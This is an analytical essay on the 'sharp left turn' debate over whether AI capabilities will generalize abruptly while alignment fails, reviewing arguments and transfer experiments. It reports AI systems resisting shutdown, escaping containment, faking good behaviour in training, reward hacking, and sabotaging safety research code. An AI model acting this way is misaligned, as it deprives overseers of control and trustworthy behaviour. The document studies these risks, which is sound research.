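In their 2022 post, Perez and Nanda looked at seven BIG-Bench tasks on which scores rose sharply once models reached a certain size. The probability that models assigned to the correct answer had risen smoothly with size, even among models too small to produce that answer. Perez and Nanda suggested tracking the probability of worrying behaviour, such as deceiving a user, in the same way, as a warning system.

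If three successive models would deceive a user once in a million conversations, once in 100,000, and once in 10,000, a thousand test conversations with each would probably reveal no deception, but the probabilities would still show a clear trend. Perez and Nanda later clarified that they expected to learn whether a dangerous behaviour would emerge, not when.

Commenters found several problems with this. Perez and Nanda had shown smooth curves only for tasks on which scores eventually jumped. If the curves also rise for tasks on which scores stay flat, a developer can't tell from a rising curve whether scores will jump. Larger models also get better at writing coherently, so the probability of a deceptive sentence may rise only because the probability of every coherent sentence does. In Wei and colleagues' data, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together before they separated.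 A developer would therefore have to compare the probabilities of deceptive and honest answers, which is possible but takes more care.

It is also unclear what to measure for a task like breaking into a computer chip's firmware, which takes a long series of actions rather than one short answer. Nanda still expected abrupt changes inside networks to matter a lot, partly because of his work on grokking.

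*Early warning signals for capabilities during training* applies the distinction in physics between first-order and second-order transitions to jumps within a training run. The network is like a marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking. In a second-order transition, the bowl gets flatter before the marble leaves it. The marble wanders more widely and takes longer to settle, so an observer can tell that something is about to change. In a first-order transition, a nearby bowl becomes deeper than the marble's own, which keeps its shape, so the marble behaves normally until it jumps.

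Neural networks seem to be capable of both kinds of transition. The proposed detector tracks a network's errors on a fixed set of examples and checks whether they start to rise and fall together. A new skill affects many examples, so their errors should begin to move together before the average improves. In a first-order transition, the detector could at best catch the change as it began. A reader asked whether a skill learned gradually would also set off the detector, in which case it would pick up learning in general rather than sudden jumps. Developers also couldn't tell from the signal alone what the new skill was for.

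### What defenders now require

Byrnes expects the transition to take perhaps a couple of years, and he doesn't require a jump within a single run. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he accepts that somebody might start a new run with a better learning method and watch the system improve without levelling off, but he would bet against it. He also expects people to waste the time that a slower change would give them.

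Yudkowsky and Soares leave the question open, concluding that "nobody knows". *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists several possibilities for what separates chatbots from general intelligence. The difference might be only a little more scale, as between chimpanzee and human brains. The architecture of current models might be too shallow. Or general intelligence might depend on a component that present algorithms lack, which one invention, or perhaps four, could supply.

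Some of these possibilities would be more sudden than others. If only scale is missing, each larger model should come somewhat closer, and developers would have several models to learn from. One invention could produce a large gap between two successive models. Four inventions might produce four smaller gaps, possibly years apart, unless the first three did little until the fourth arrived, as with the ten skills.

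Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AI to cross a clear line. They point out that computers didn't begin to play chess as well as people on any particular day, but certainly did so by the time one could crush the world champion. They also think an AI could cause human extinction without being vastly more intelligent than people. Their argument requires AI to pass a threshold at some point, but not suddenly.

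### The exchange with Clara Collier

In *More Was Possible* (September 2025), Collier argued that without "some radical discontinuity" it is very hard to believe that AI will certainly kill everyone or that all attempts to prevent this must fail. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier answered that there will be more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

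*Contra Collier on IABIED* compares the problem to an asteroid on course for Earth. Experience from earlier spaceflights would help, but people would still have only one chance to deflect that asteroid. Similarly, developers can learn from an AI that tries to take over the world and fails, but that doesn't give them experience with one strong enough to succeed. Slow progress also helps only if the alignment work developers do one day still applies to the next day's systems.

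Clara Collier conceded in the comments that she had been wrong to describe the book as depending on an intelligence explosion, but maintained that it needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. In the book's story, a company leaves an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to escape. Another commenter objected that Sable's thoughts are not new, because the book mentions models that considered how to avoid retraining as early as 2024, and that Sable is just better at acting on them. Collier answered that if Sable differs only in degree, what developers learned from the earlier models ought to help them contain it.

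Collier's other reply is that the asteroid comparison assumes a system that can take over the world, and she doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could. She expects a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms human experts but cannot defeat humanity by itself. The outcome in that range would depend on how people and other AI systems respond. Biologists she spoke to doubted that an AI could design the organisms it would need without many slow experiments. She is also not convinced that AI would become technically brilliant and good at long-term planning at the same time.

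The example with ten skills can support Collier here. If a takeover needed all ten and skill in biology stayed at 10%, perhaps for lack of laboratory data, even perfect performance on the other nine would leave a 10% chance of success. But a capable system could look for a plan that did not involve biology. The easier it is to replace one skill with another, the less likely a sudden jump becomes, and the riskier it is to rely on a missing skill for protection.

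The asteroid comparison shows that even if progress is slow, nobody gets a second chance after a fatal mistake, but it doesn't show that the first attempt will fail. That depends on how much people can learn from the weaker systems. Collier agrees that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but she objects to the book's certainty. A gradual change would make that certainty much harder to justify.

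### If the change takes years

A system that took three years to become good at subjects outside its training would still have generalized far, so claim 1 does not depend on speed. Claim 1a could also hold, because a shared skill that improved slowly would still raise performance in many domains together, but claim 1b would clearly be false.

Krakovna and her colleagues described two ways humans could fail to intervene. They might not notice the change, or they might notice it but be unable to solve the problem in time. People would be unlikely to miss a change that went on for years, but they could still fail in the second way. If a company trained a new model every six months, a two-year transition would give its engineers about four models to study and correct. Two years would be a much tighter deadline for governments that had to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections.

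How capable a system is when the change begins may matter as much as how long the change takes. *it matters when the first sharp left turn happens* argues that a turn in a weak system would be fairly safe, because researchers could study how its alignment failed and prepare for stronger systems. They might also put weak models in situations that encourage such failures. If the first turn came near human level, researchers could not have studied problems such as deception beforehand. One commenter thought researchers could safely run even human-level systems inside a simulation, but others doubted that the simulation would contain them. A slow change that began near human level could therefore be more dangerous than an abrupt one in a system too weak to do much harm.

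## Why alignment is expected to fail at the same time

An AI system that became good at almost everything would be much less dangerous if it went on doing what its developers intended. Soares predicts that it will not, for a reason that does not depend on how quickly the change happens. The argument has four steps:

1. False beliefs and bad plans lead to failures in every domain, so training and experience correct them.
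2. Nothing comparable corrects a system's goals.
3. A general method of thinking can serve many different goals.
4. A system that becomes more general therefore need not keep the goals it seemed to have.

Step 3 is similar to how a better map helps a driver reach any destination without determining which one. Soares says the attractor well, the pull of many kinds of training towards good thinking, has "a free parameter", which is what the system is trying to achieve. He sees no similarly strong pull towards the goals the system's developers prefer.

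Step 2 is less obvious, because developers do try to correct goals by penalizing behaviour they dislike. In a passage of *AGI Ruin* that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky answers that a goal can fit every case in training and still be wrong in a wider range of cases.

Suppose an agent orders stock for a warehouse, and the company scores it by the stock figures on a screen. The agent's goal might be full shelves or high figures. If the agent wrongly believes that deliveries take two days instead of five, the shelves empty and the figures fall, so training corrects the belief either way. But the two goals earn the same score until the agent finds a way to edit the figures.

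Training can even favour the wrong goal. If raters mistakenly reject 2% of true answers, a system that always tells the truth gets their approval 98% of the time, while one that aims for approval could reach 100%. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that training's bias towards simple solutions helps intelligent behaviour generalize more than it helps aligned behaviour. On this view, the main danger is that an AI will understand what its supervisors want but pursue a different goal.

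The four steps show only that a system's goals might turn out wrong, so Soares's prediction that alignment will fail needs a further reason.

### Why a system might work around its restrictions

Developers usually want a system to achieve a goal and accept limits, such as letting people switch it off. Soares points out that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay running, since it can't finish its work once it is off. A weak system may never recognize this, but one that reasons well about everything will notice that the limit interferes with its goal and can look for a way around it.

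Soares compares trained restrictions to mistakes in arithmetic, which people abandon once they learn to calculate properly. But while a wrong sum conflicts with the rest of arithmetic, a restriction conflicts with a system's goals only if the system wants something else more. If the system cared about accepting shutdown as much as about its task, better reasoning would help it accept shutdown more reliably. Soares's argument works best against restrictions that are mere habits, trained into a system whose main goal is something else. He does say that alignment fails "by default", without a technical solution, and he grants that human developers have a better chance than natural selection because they can foresee the problem.

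### Contraception and genetic fitness

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people with high inclusive genetic fitness, which means success at passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives, and it did so through drives such as hunger and sexual desire. Early humans could not reason about genes, so their behaviour did not reveal that they didn't care about fitness itself. Their descendants can reason about genes, but they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Soares notes that people are often keen to have more accurate beliefs but are not eager to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

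An older essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, makes the same point using the example of taste. Human taste buds suited a world where people lived near starvation and ate foods like apples and roast rabbit, but people now use them in a world of cheap chocolate.

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, 2022) responds to the objection that humans do care about having children. Soares asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a device that finds safe places with plenty of food more efficiently. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. Most parents would also keep loving a child who somehow moved to a body without genes. Soares distinguishes the claim that humans don't maximize fitness from the more controversial claim that a future run by an AI would be poor if the AI cared about goodness only as much as humans care about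 fitness. His reason for the second claim is that two goals that agree in ordinary circumstances tend to diverge when someone pursues one of them to an extreme.

The best-known replies came later. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) argues that alignment should be judged only by its result, in this case the number of copies of a species' genes. Humans have more than 10,000 times as many as a typical great ape species. Cannell says a real alignment failure would have meant people becoming too clever to reproduce and going extinct. Cannell adds that if such failures were common, we should find ruins of other intelligent species that died out.

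Commenters objected that natural selection does not favour large populations. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours will spread even if it makes the whole species less fertile and the population shrinks, because selection depends on how common a gene is relative to its rivals. By that standard, a person who could raise six children and chooses to have one is doing badly. Cannell replied that the exact measure does not matter, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable one.

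Developers would care more about results than about whether an AI shared their exact aim, which favours Cannell. But the human result is not final. Byrnes notes that birth rates in most countries are now well below the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keep a population stable, and the technology that lets people act on their own preferences is still improving. The missing ruins are also weak evidence, because if only one species on Earth ever reached this level of intelligence, there was no other species to fail.

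Katja Grace also denies that humans have abandoned natural selection. As Byrnes summarizes her case and Cannell's, most people still want children, and humans or their descendants may one day settle the universe, which would naturally extend their genetic success. Byrnes thinks the dispute has no answer, because evolution never had an intention that could settle it. Two designers could have built the same early humans, one wanting "genes of any kind" and the other wanting DNA specifically. If people later replaced their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute, the first designer would be pleased and the second horrified.

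Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that fitness was never the target. He imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour. All the light ones breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. In his example, each copy of the gene for lightness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the gene for darkness leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the genes' fitness, which only measures how strongly the breeder selected for the target, lightness.

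Natural selection likewise favoured particular traits, and different ones at different times. Sotala argues that humans have mostly kept the desires it gave them, including the desires to have sex, have children and protect them. He also thinks contraception is a poor example of a break with the past, because people limited the size of their families long before it existed, sometimes by infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers. An AI whose developers always selected for the same thing might therefore keep its goals even more reliably than humans have.

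This is a good objection to the claim that humans betrayed evolution, but it is less reassuring about AI than Sotala suggests. If minds keep the specific traits that training rewarded, the warehouse agent will keep whichever of its two goals it learned. Developers would still have to make sure they rewarded the traits they intended.

Pope instead objects that a human brain keeps learning throughout life, so a prehistoric forager and a modern office worker are products of separate training runs in different surroundings. Their differences are therefore weak evidence of what one trained system will do in a new situation. He adds that the brain's learning process never referred to genetic fitness, so it is unsurprising that people do not aim for it. Learning during life accounts for many modern tastes, though an adult may like ice cream on first trying it.

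### Whether good judgment generalizes further

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge reaches the opposite conclusion to Yudkowsky because he thinks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one. People can readily say whether an imaginary situation would be good but find it much harder to bring about, and young children know what they want long before they can get it.

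He finds the same pattern in AI. Many companies train language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people would prefer them. The reward model is often a small addition to the main model, which suggests that judging takes little extra learning. Language models also pick up human values from ordinary text, since people discuss them constantly. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, but this caution does not help it carry out a difficult plan.

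Optimists argue that people can give an AI preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes illustrates this with the example of a plague. He has no idea how to make one, but he is firmly against anyone doing so.

Soares had already answered part of this in 2022. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that a cleverer chimpanzee would be more willing than a cleverer squirrel to give up its hunger for genetic fitness. An agent can understand a goal without adopting it, and Millidge's evidence about language models mainly concerns understanding. Millidge admits that he does not fully know how developers would instil values in an agent whose behaviour comes partly from habit and partly from planning.

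He also accepts that an AI could find flaws in its judge. Suppose the judge is a reward model that wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000. If an agent proposes ten bad plans, the judge will almost certainly reject them all. But if the agent searches through a million bad plans, about 100 will pass, and if it is looking for the highest score, it may choose one of them. So a judge can be better than the agent on ordinary cases and still fail when the agent searches hard enough.

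In 2023, Pope considered whether alignment techniques survive improvements in AI. He listed eight techniques, such as training on human feedback, and eleven advances in capability, such as more efficient use of compute. He expected none of the 88 pairs to interfere catastrophically. He thought a new type of network might require engineers to adjust their settings, but not to start again. He made an exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure, and he suggested testing pairs at random to check his prediction.

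Most of the advances on Pope's list made training cheaper or more stable. They are weak evidence about an advance that lets a system invent new plans, because that would change which situations the system faces as well as how well it handles them. Pope considers it riskier for AI systems to keep revising their own training data, because most of a model's values come from data and the effects could build up over generations of models. He still thinks the risk is manageable, since training a model to act a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances.

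### Supervised systems and systems that change their own options

Byrnes reconciles the two sides by arguing that they have different systems in mind. The optimistic case applies to an AI whose users judge each new idea or option before the AI builds on it. The pessimistic case applies to a system that generates, selects and accumulates ideas by itself, because each discovery gives it choices that its training did not cover. The scientific method works as well on the new questions as on the old ones, but no experiment shows which of the new options is good.

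In Byrnes's story, the demigod Ev gave the humans she designed an appetite that served them well in Africa. They later invented ice cream, which satisfies that appetite more directly than anything she tested, and then drugs that suppress it. Byrnes suspects that technology often develops towards things that satisfy innate drives without achieving what the drives were for.

An optimist could answer that a system which really wants to be helpful will use its inventiveness only to help. If it is designing a protein, it will look for new ideas about proteins, not new ways to satisfy itself. Soares has argued that such inventiveness requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its aims as well. Byrnes is unsure and considers the step "neither fine-by-default nor doomed", though he leans towards pessimism overall.

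One reader thought Byrnes underrated how much more guidance AI receives than Ev's humans did. Language models are trained on court judgments, works of philosophy and millions of personal stories, while Ev gave humans a few crude drives. Byrnes agreed that developers can do better than Ev, but said we can't tell from today's models whether their motives would survive a change they have not yet gone through. He thought testing before release would help only so far, because he has watched people all his life and still cannot predict what humanity will want in the distant future.

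### How human-like safe motives must be

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence would use its power to satisfy them at humanity's expense. Joe Carlsmith replies to the book in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He finds it plausible that AI motives will be alien. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme power would create a world of almost no value to humans. But he argues that developers only need a system that follows instructions safely, which he thinks leaves much more room for error.

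The difference is whether the motive applies to outcomes or to one's own actions. Someone who wants there to be as few lies as possible might tell one lie now to prevent five later, but someone who simply refuses to lie would not, even if more lies result. Carlsmith wants an AI to refuse to seize power in the same way, whatever seizing it might achieve.

He imagines two AIs that behave honestly throughout training. One cares about honesty, and the other about "schmonesty", an alien concept that differs from honesty in some unusual cases. If caring about honesty would keep the first AI from seizing power, caring about schmonesty might do the same for the second, as long as the two concepts agree in the situations the AIs actually face. Similarly, image classifiers recognize cats in a somewhat inhuman way, and certain altered pictures fool them but not people, yet they usually classify new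 photographs of cats correctly. Asking a system for the most catlike image possible would be a much harder test of its concept of a cat.

Carlsmith concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares have argued for the fragility of value but not of corrigibility. To show that corrigibility is fragile, they would have to explain why a small error in an AI's reasons for obeying should lead to a catastrophic grab for power rather than to harmless odd behavior.

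He also thinks AI developers have an advantage over evolution. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them want it. Language models learn what people mean by "honest" and "helpful" early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. The advantage is somewhat weaker than this comparison suggests, because people understood what grandchildren were long before they knew about genes, and evolution still did not make grandchildren their only aim.

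Carlsmith concedes several problems:

- An AI that has to achieve a long-term result may find a harmful method that its prohibitions do not mention. Forbidding lies does not rule out taking over without lying.
- A prohibition with too little weight gives way when the stakes are high, and one with too much weight makes the AI too cautious to be useful.
- An AI might behave well in training only to mislead its developers. His comparison with cats does not cover this, since no image classifier is trying to deceive anyone.

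Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly meet situations unlike those in its training because it was more intelligent and had more options. Carlsmith answers that developers could increase a system's intelligence while it had no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. This would be easiest with systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help make later ones safe. This approach would not help with a system that became more capable while already at work, the case that worries Byrnes. Carlsmith calls reliance on powerful AI with alien motives extremely scary and thinks people should try hard to avoid it.

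### What experiments show about the asymmetry

The first clear demonstrations came from small systems. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it shared its simulated world with an expert that always knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner and collected penalties, although it could still find its way around obstacles well.

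In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples and shields that protected it from monsters. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone.

These agents kept their skills in new conditions while pursuing the wrong goal, as steps 2 and 3 of the argument predict. But they did not become more general, and more varied training would probably have corrected both faults. The experiments show that skills can carry over without the intended goal, but not that this will usually happen.

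Later work on language models found that bad behaviour can spread well beyond the task it was trained on. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

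In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, so it does not depend on great intelligence.

These results count against Pope's expectation that training mainly affects similar behaviour in similar circumstances. He had also argued that a small part of a model's data was unlikely to interfere catastrophically with its alignment. However, he was writing about the mixed text used in pre-training, while these researchers trained finished models only on bad examples.

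The results are also evidence against the idea that alignment is just a collection of separate habits. If one kind of bad conduct brings others with it, a model must somehow represent them together, and good conduct might spread too. Researchers at OpenAI found an internal pattern associated with a "toxic persona" that helped control the effect, and a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model's behaviour. Qureshi's notes on an interview about related work describe internal representations of traits such as maliciousness, which researchers can monitor and strengthen or weaken. According to the notes, unwanted traits may also pass from one model to another that learns from its output, even after developers remove the visibly bad examples.

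An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to Soares's prediction, because the misbehaviour began while a model was learning a task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Its good behaviour had not carried over from one kind of task to the other, although it was competent at both. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting mostly prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the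 model still cheated.

Carlsmith observes that most misconduct in current models serves purposes people can recognize, such as completing a task or being helpful, rather than alien goals. He also complains that people who worry about alignment count failures as evidence but ignore the many new situations in which models behave well. Everyday chatbot use provides many examples of good behaviour, but they come mostly from systems working under supervision, where Byrnes would also expect alignment to hold.

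## What current AI systems show about transfer

Alignment can fall behind capabilities in the way Soares predicts only if capabilities generalize far. Researchers can partly test whether they do by training an existing model in one domain and measuring how its performance changes in others. An improvement in another domain that comes from this training is called transfer.

### What would count as evidence

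Soares says some evidence might change his mind, such as AI passing certain thresholds without a sharp turn, but that evidence is hard to specify. A full superintelligence that arrived without such a turn would convince him, but too late to affect what he works on. He listed results he would not count, such as good answers to moral questions, partly so he could refer to the list when people cite them against him. But he does not say how much transfer he expects to see before the turn, or how little would make him doubt that the turn will happen.

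In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that nobody can produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they think a theory about how training works should also predict something about weaker systems. They say that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a model's motives, because developers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could explain away any behaviour this way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

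A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to their insistence on empirical evidence. Theory is sometimes enough. Engineers can trust a calculation that a bridge will fall without watching it happen, because the same theory has worked for many other bridges, but theories of superintelligence have no comparable record.

People who think AI will stay safe and people who expect a sharp left turn both predict that weak, supervised systems will mostly behave well, so good behaviour today does little to settle the disagreement. The optimists' forecast about superintelligence is therefore as hard to test in advance as the pessimists'. Either forecast may be right, but neither side has good grounds for near-certainty when its forecast is so hard to test.

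The part of the claim about capabilities is easier to test, because people who disagree about it should expect different results from current models. If training builds one general method, a model that gets better at mathematics should also get better at programming, planning and puzzles. If a model instead learns thousands of separate skills, training on one subject should mainly improve that subject and closely related ones, and each new subject should take new data, as Pope expects. Improvement in several subjects might also mean only that the model already had the skills from pre-training and now uses them more often.

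The cleanest experiment would exclude one domain entirely from a model's training, then check whether performance in that domain improved as developers added other domains. Researchers can't do this with commercial models, because the training data covers nearly every subject. Instead, they often take a base model, which has had only pre-training, train it further in one domain, and test it in the others.

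### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than twenty publicly available reasoning models. In most of the models that had become good at mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other domains.

To find out why, they trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME 2024, an American school competition, from 13% to 56%, and imitation raised it to 52%. Reinforcement learning also raised the programming score from 30% to 41% and the score on graduate-level science questions from 43% to 58%. Imitation lowered the programming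 score and reduced the score for following instructions from 69% to 42%.

Huan and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the average percentage gain outside mathematics by the average percentage gain in mathematics. For other reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning scored about 80% on this index. But most of that came from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored only 10.7% in their evaluation. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same base model and got 54.3%. With that starting point, the index would be only about 14%. The base model could presumably answer many of the planning questions already, but not in a form that the original scoring accepted.

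Cheng and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning with mathematics problems from the same collection, on both the Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, before and after training.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
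| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Questions about a text (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

Mathematics training helped Qwen with programming, science and planning, but made it worse at using tools and following instructions. Gemma got worse at science and planning and better at using tools, but it is a weaker test of transfer because it gained only two points in mathematics. Huan and colleagues had found a slight improvement in following instructions with the same Qwen model, so even the direction of transfer seems to depend on details of the training. The large rises on CoQA may reflect tidier answers more than better reading, since the scoring compares an answer's words with those of a reference answer and penalizes extra text.

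If a model relied on one general method, practising mathematics should not make it worse at using tools. The losses in tool use are consistent with a collection of skills that compete with each other. Training might instead have changed a habit, such as how the model formats its answers, without making it less capable.

### New abilities or better access to old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes a model use abilities it already has. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

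Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 60% and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 5.5% to 30%. But given 500 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost always solve both at least once, while the trained model would solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of one set of mathematics problems than its trained version. To check that the base models were not just guessing, the researchers read the working on the hardest problems those models had solved. On one test, 24 of 25 such problems had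 at least one valid solution. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning made models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce, while imitating a stronger model could add new reasoning.

If they are right, much of the transfer that Huan and colleagues saw probably came from pre-training. That would count against the idea that practice in one field teaches a model to solve problems in fields it has never met. A model could still have a general method, since one would be most likely to form during pre-training on text about every subject, and reinforcement learning might bring it out. Better access to an old ability can also matter as much in practice as a new one, because a model that finds the right answer once in 500 attempts is of little use without a verifier to pick it out.

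Cheng and colleagues found that the result depends on the test. With 1,024 attempts at the AIME 2024 problems, Qwen solved 90% before mathematics training and 83% after, a difference of two problems out of 30. On the 2025 problems, it solved 77% before and 83% after. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, mathematics training raised the share of puzzles solved from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training raised it to 67%.

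They explain both gains and losses with a mathematical model in which an AI picks a strategy from a fixed list, then carries it out. Let S be the strategies that training favours for a particular problem, and M the strategies that can solve it. After long training, the chance of choosing one that works is

P(S and M) / P(S),

where both probabilities come from the base model. Suppose the base model tries algebra 60% of the time on a new kind of puzzle, a systematic search 30% and a sketch 10%, and that mathematics training has favoured algebra and search. If the puzzle needs a search, the chance of choosing the right strategy rises from 30% to 33%, which is 0.3/0.9. If it needs a sketch, the chance falls from 10% to zero. Scores can therefore move in either direction in a domain the training never touched, although the AI has learned no new strategy.

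To see whether real models behave like this, Cheng and colleagues had another language model sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question, among up to 16 solutions, fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. However, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies may be new, or the base model may use them only once in a hundred attempts. The mathematical model can't show which is true, because its list of strategies is fixed from the start.

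The best case for real transfer comes from training on puzzles. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics, then gave it 100 very hard mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. The share it solved rose from 16% to 23% after it learned to imitate another model's puzzle solutions. Reinforcement learning on puzzles raised it to 29%, or to 36% with a bonus for unusual correct solutions.

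The researchers also labelled the steps in the model's reasoning. Before the puzzle training, the model almost never tried out a hypothesis or backtracked after a mistake when it did mathematics. Afterwards it did both. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made it calculate and check for longer stretches, but cut the hypotheses by 70% and the backtracking by 80%. The bonus for unusual solutions restored much of both, which probably explains the higher score.

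The model's way of working on puzzles therefore carried over to mathematics, as Soares would expect. But the model had already learned a lot of mathematics, so it was making better use of that knowledge. It also learned some of its new habits by imitating a more capable model. And 32 attempts are too few to answer Yue and colleagues, because some of their base models caught up only after hundreds.

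### Which subjects help which

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each copy of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one subject (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles) and tested every copy on all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Training | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
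| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

All four kinds of training improved the model's performance at mathematics by a similar amount, so it probably learned most of that mathematics in pre-training and needed only some further training to use it. Yang and colleagues offer the same explanation. It also fits *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with responses scored by a reward model, improved performance at mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

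The logic problems were about an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. Training on them raised the model's logic score from 21% to 98%, but its score on other puzzles rose only from 2.8% to 6.2%.

Transfer can also run mostly one way. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models that learned to pick the best of several mathematics answers also got better at choosing between computer programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics.

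Transfer in these experiments was largest where the base model probably already knew the most. This counts against the sharp left turn claim, which is about subjects with little or no training material. A defender can reasonably answer that most of the models were small, with 14 billion weights or fewer, and that a general method might appear only in larger ones.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

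Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared about a hundred public language models and found that a single underlying quantity explained most of the differences between their scores. This looks like evidence for general intelligence, which is how psychologists have long interpreted correlations between human test scores.

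The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar idea to put models on one scale even if they took different tests. It gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses these numbers so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the real scores. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If one number per model predicts most scores well, the models must differ mainly in overall level rather than in which subjects they are good at.

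But scores can also be correlated because of how companies spend their money. Suppose a company trains its models separately in ten subjects, with no transfer between them, and doubles its spending on every subject each year. The scores would all rise together, and one number per model would predict them very well. Similarly, rich cities tend to have both better hospitals and better orchestras because they have more money to spend on each.

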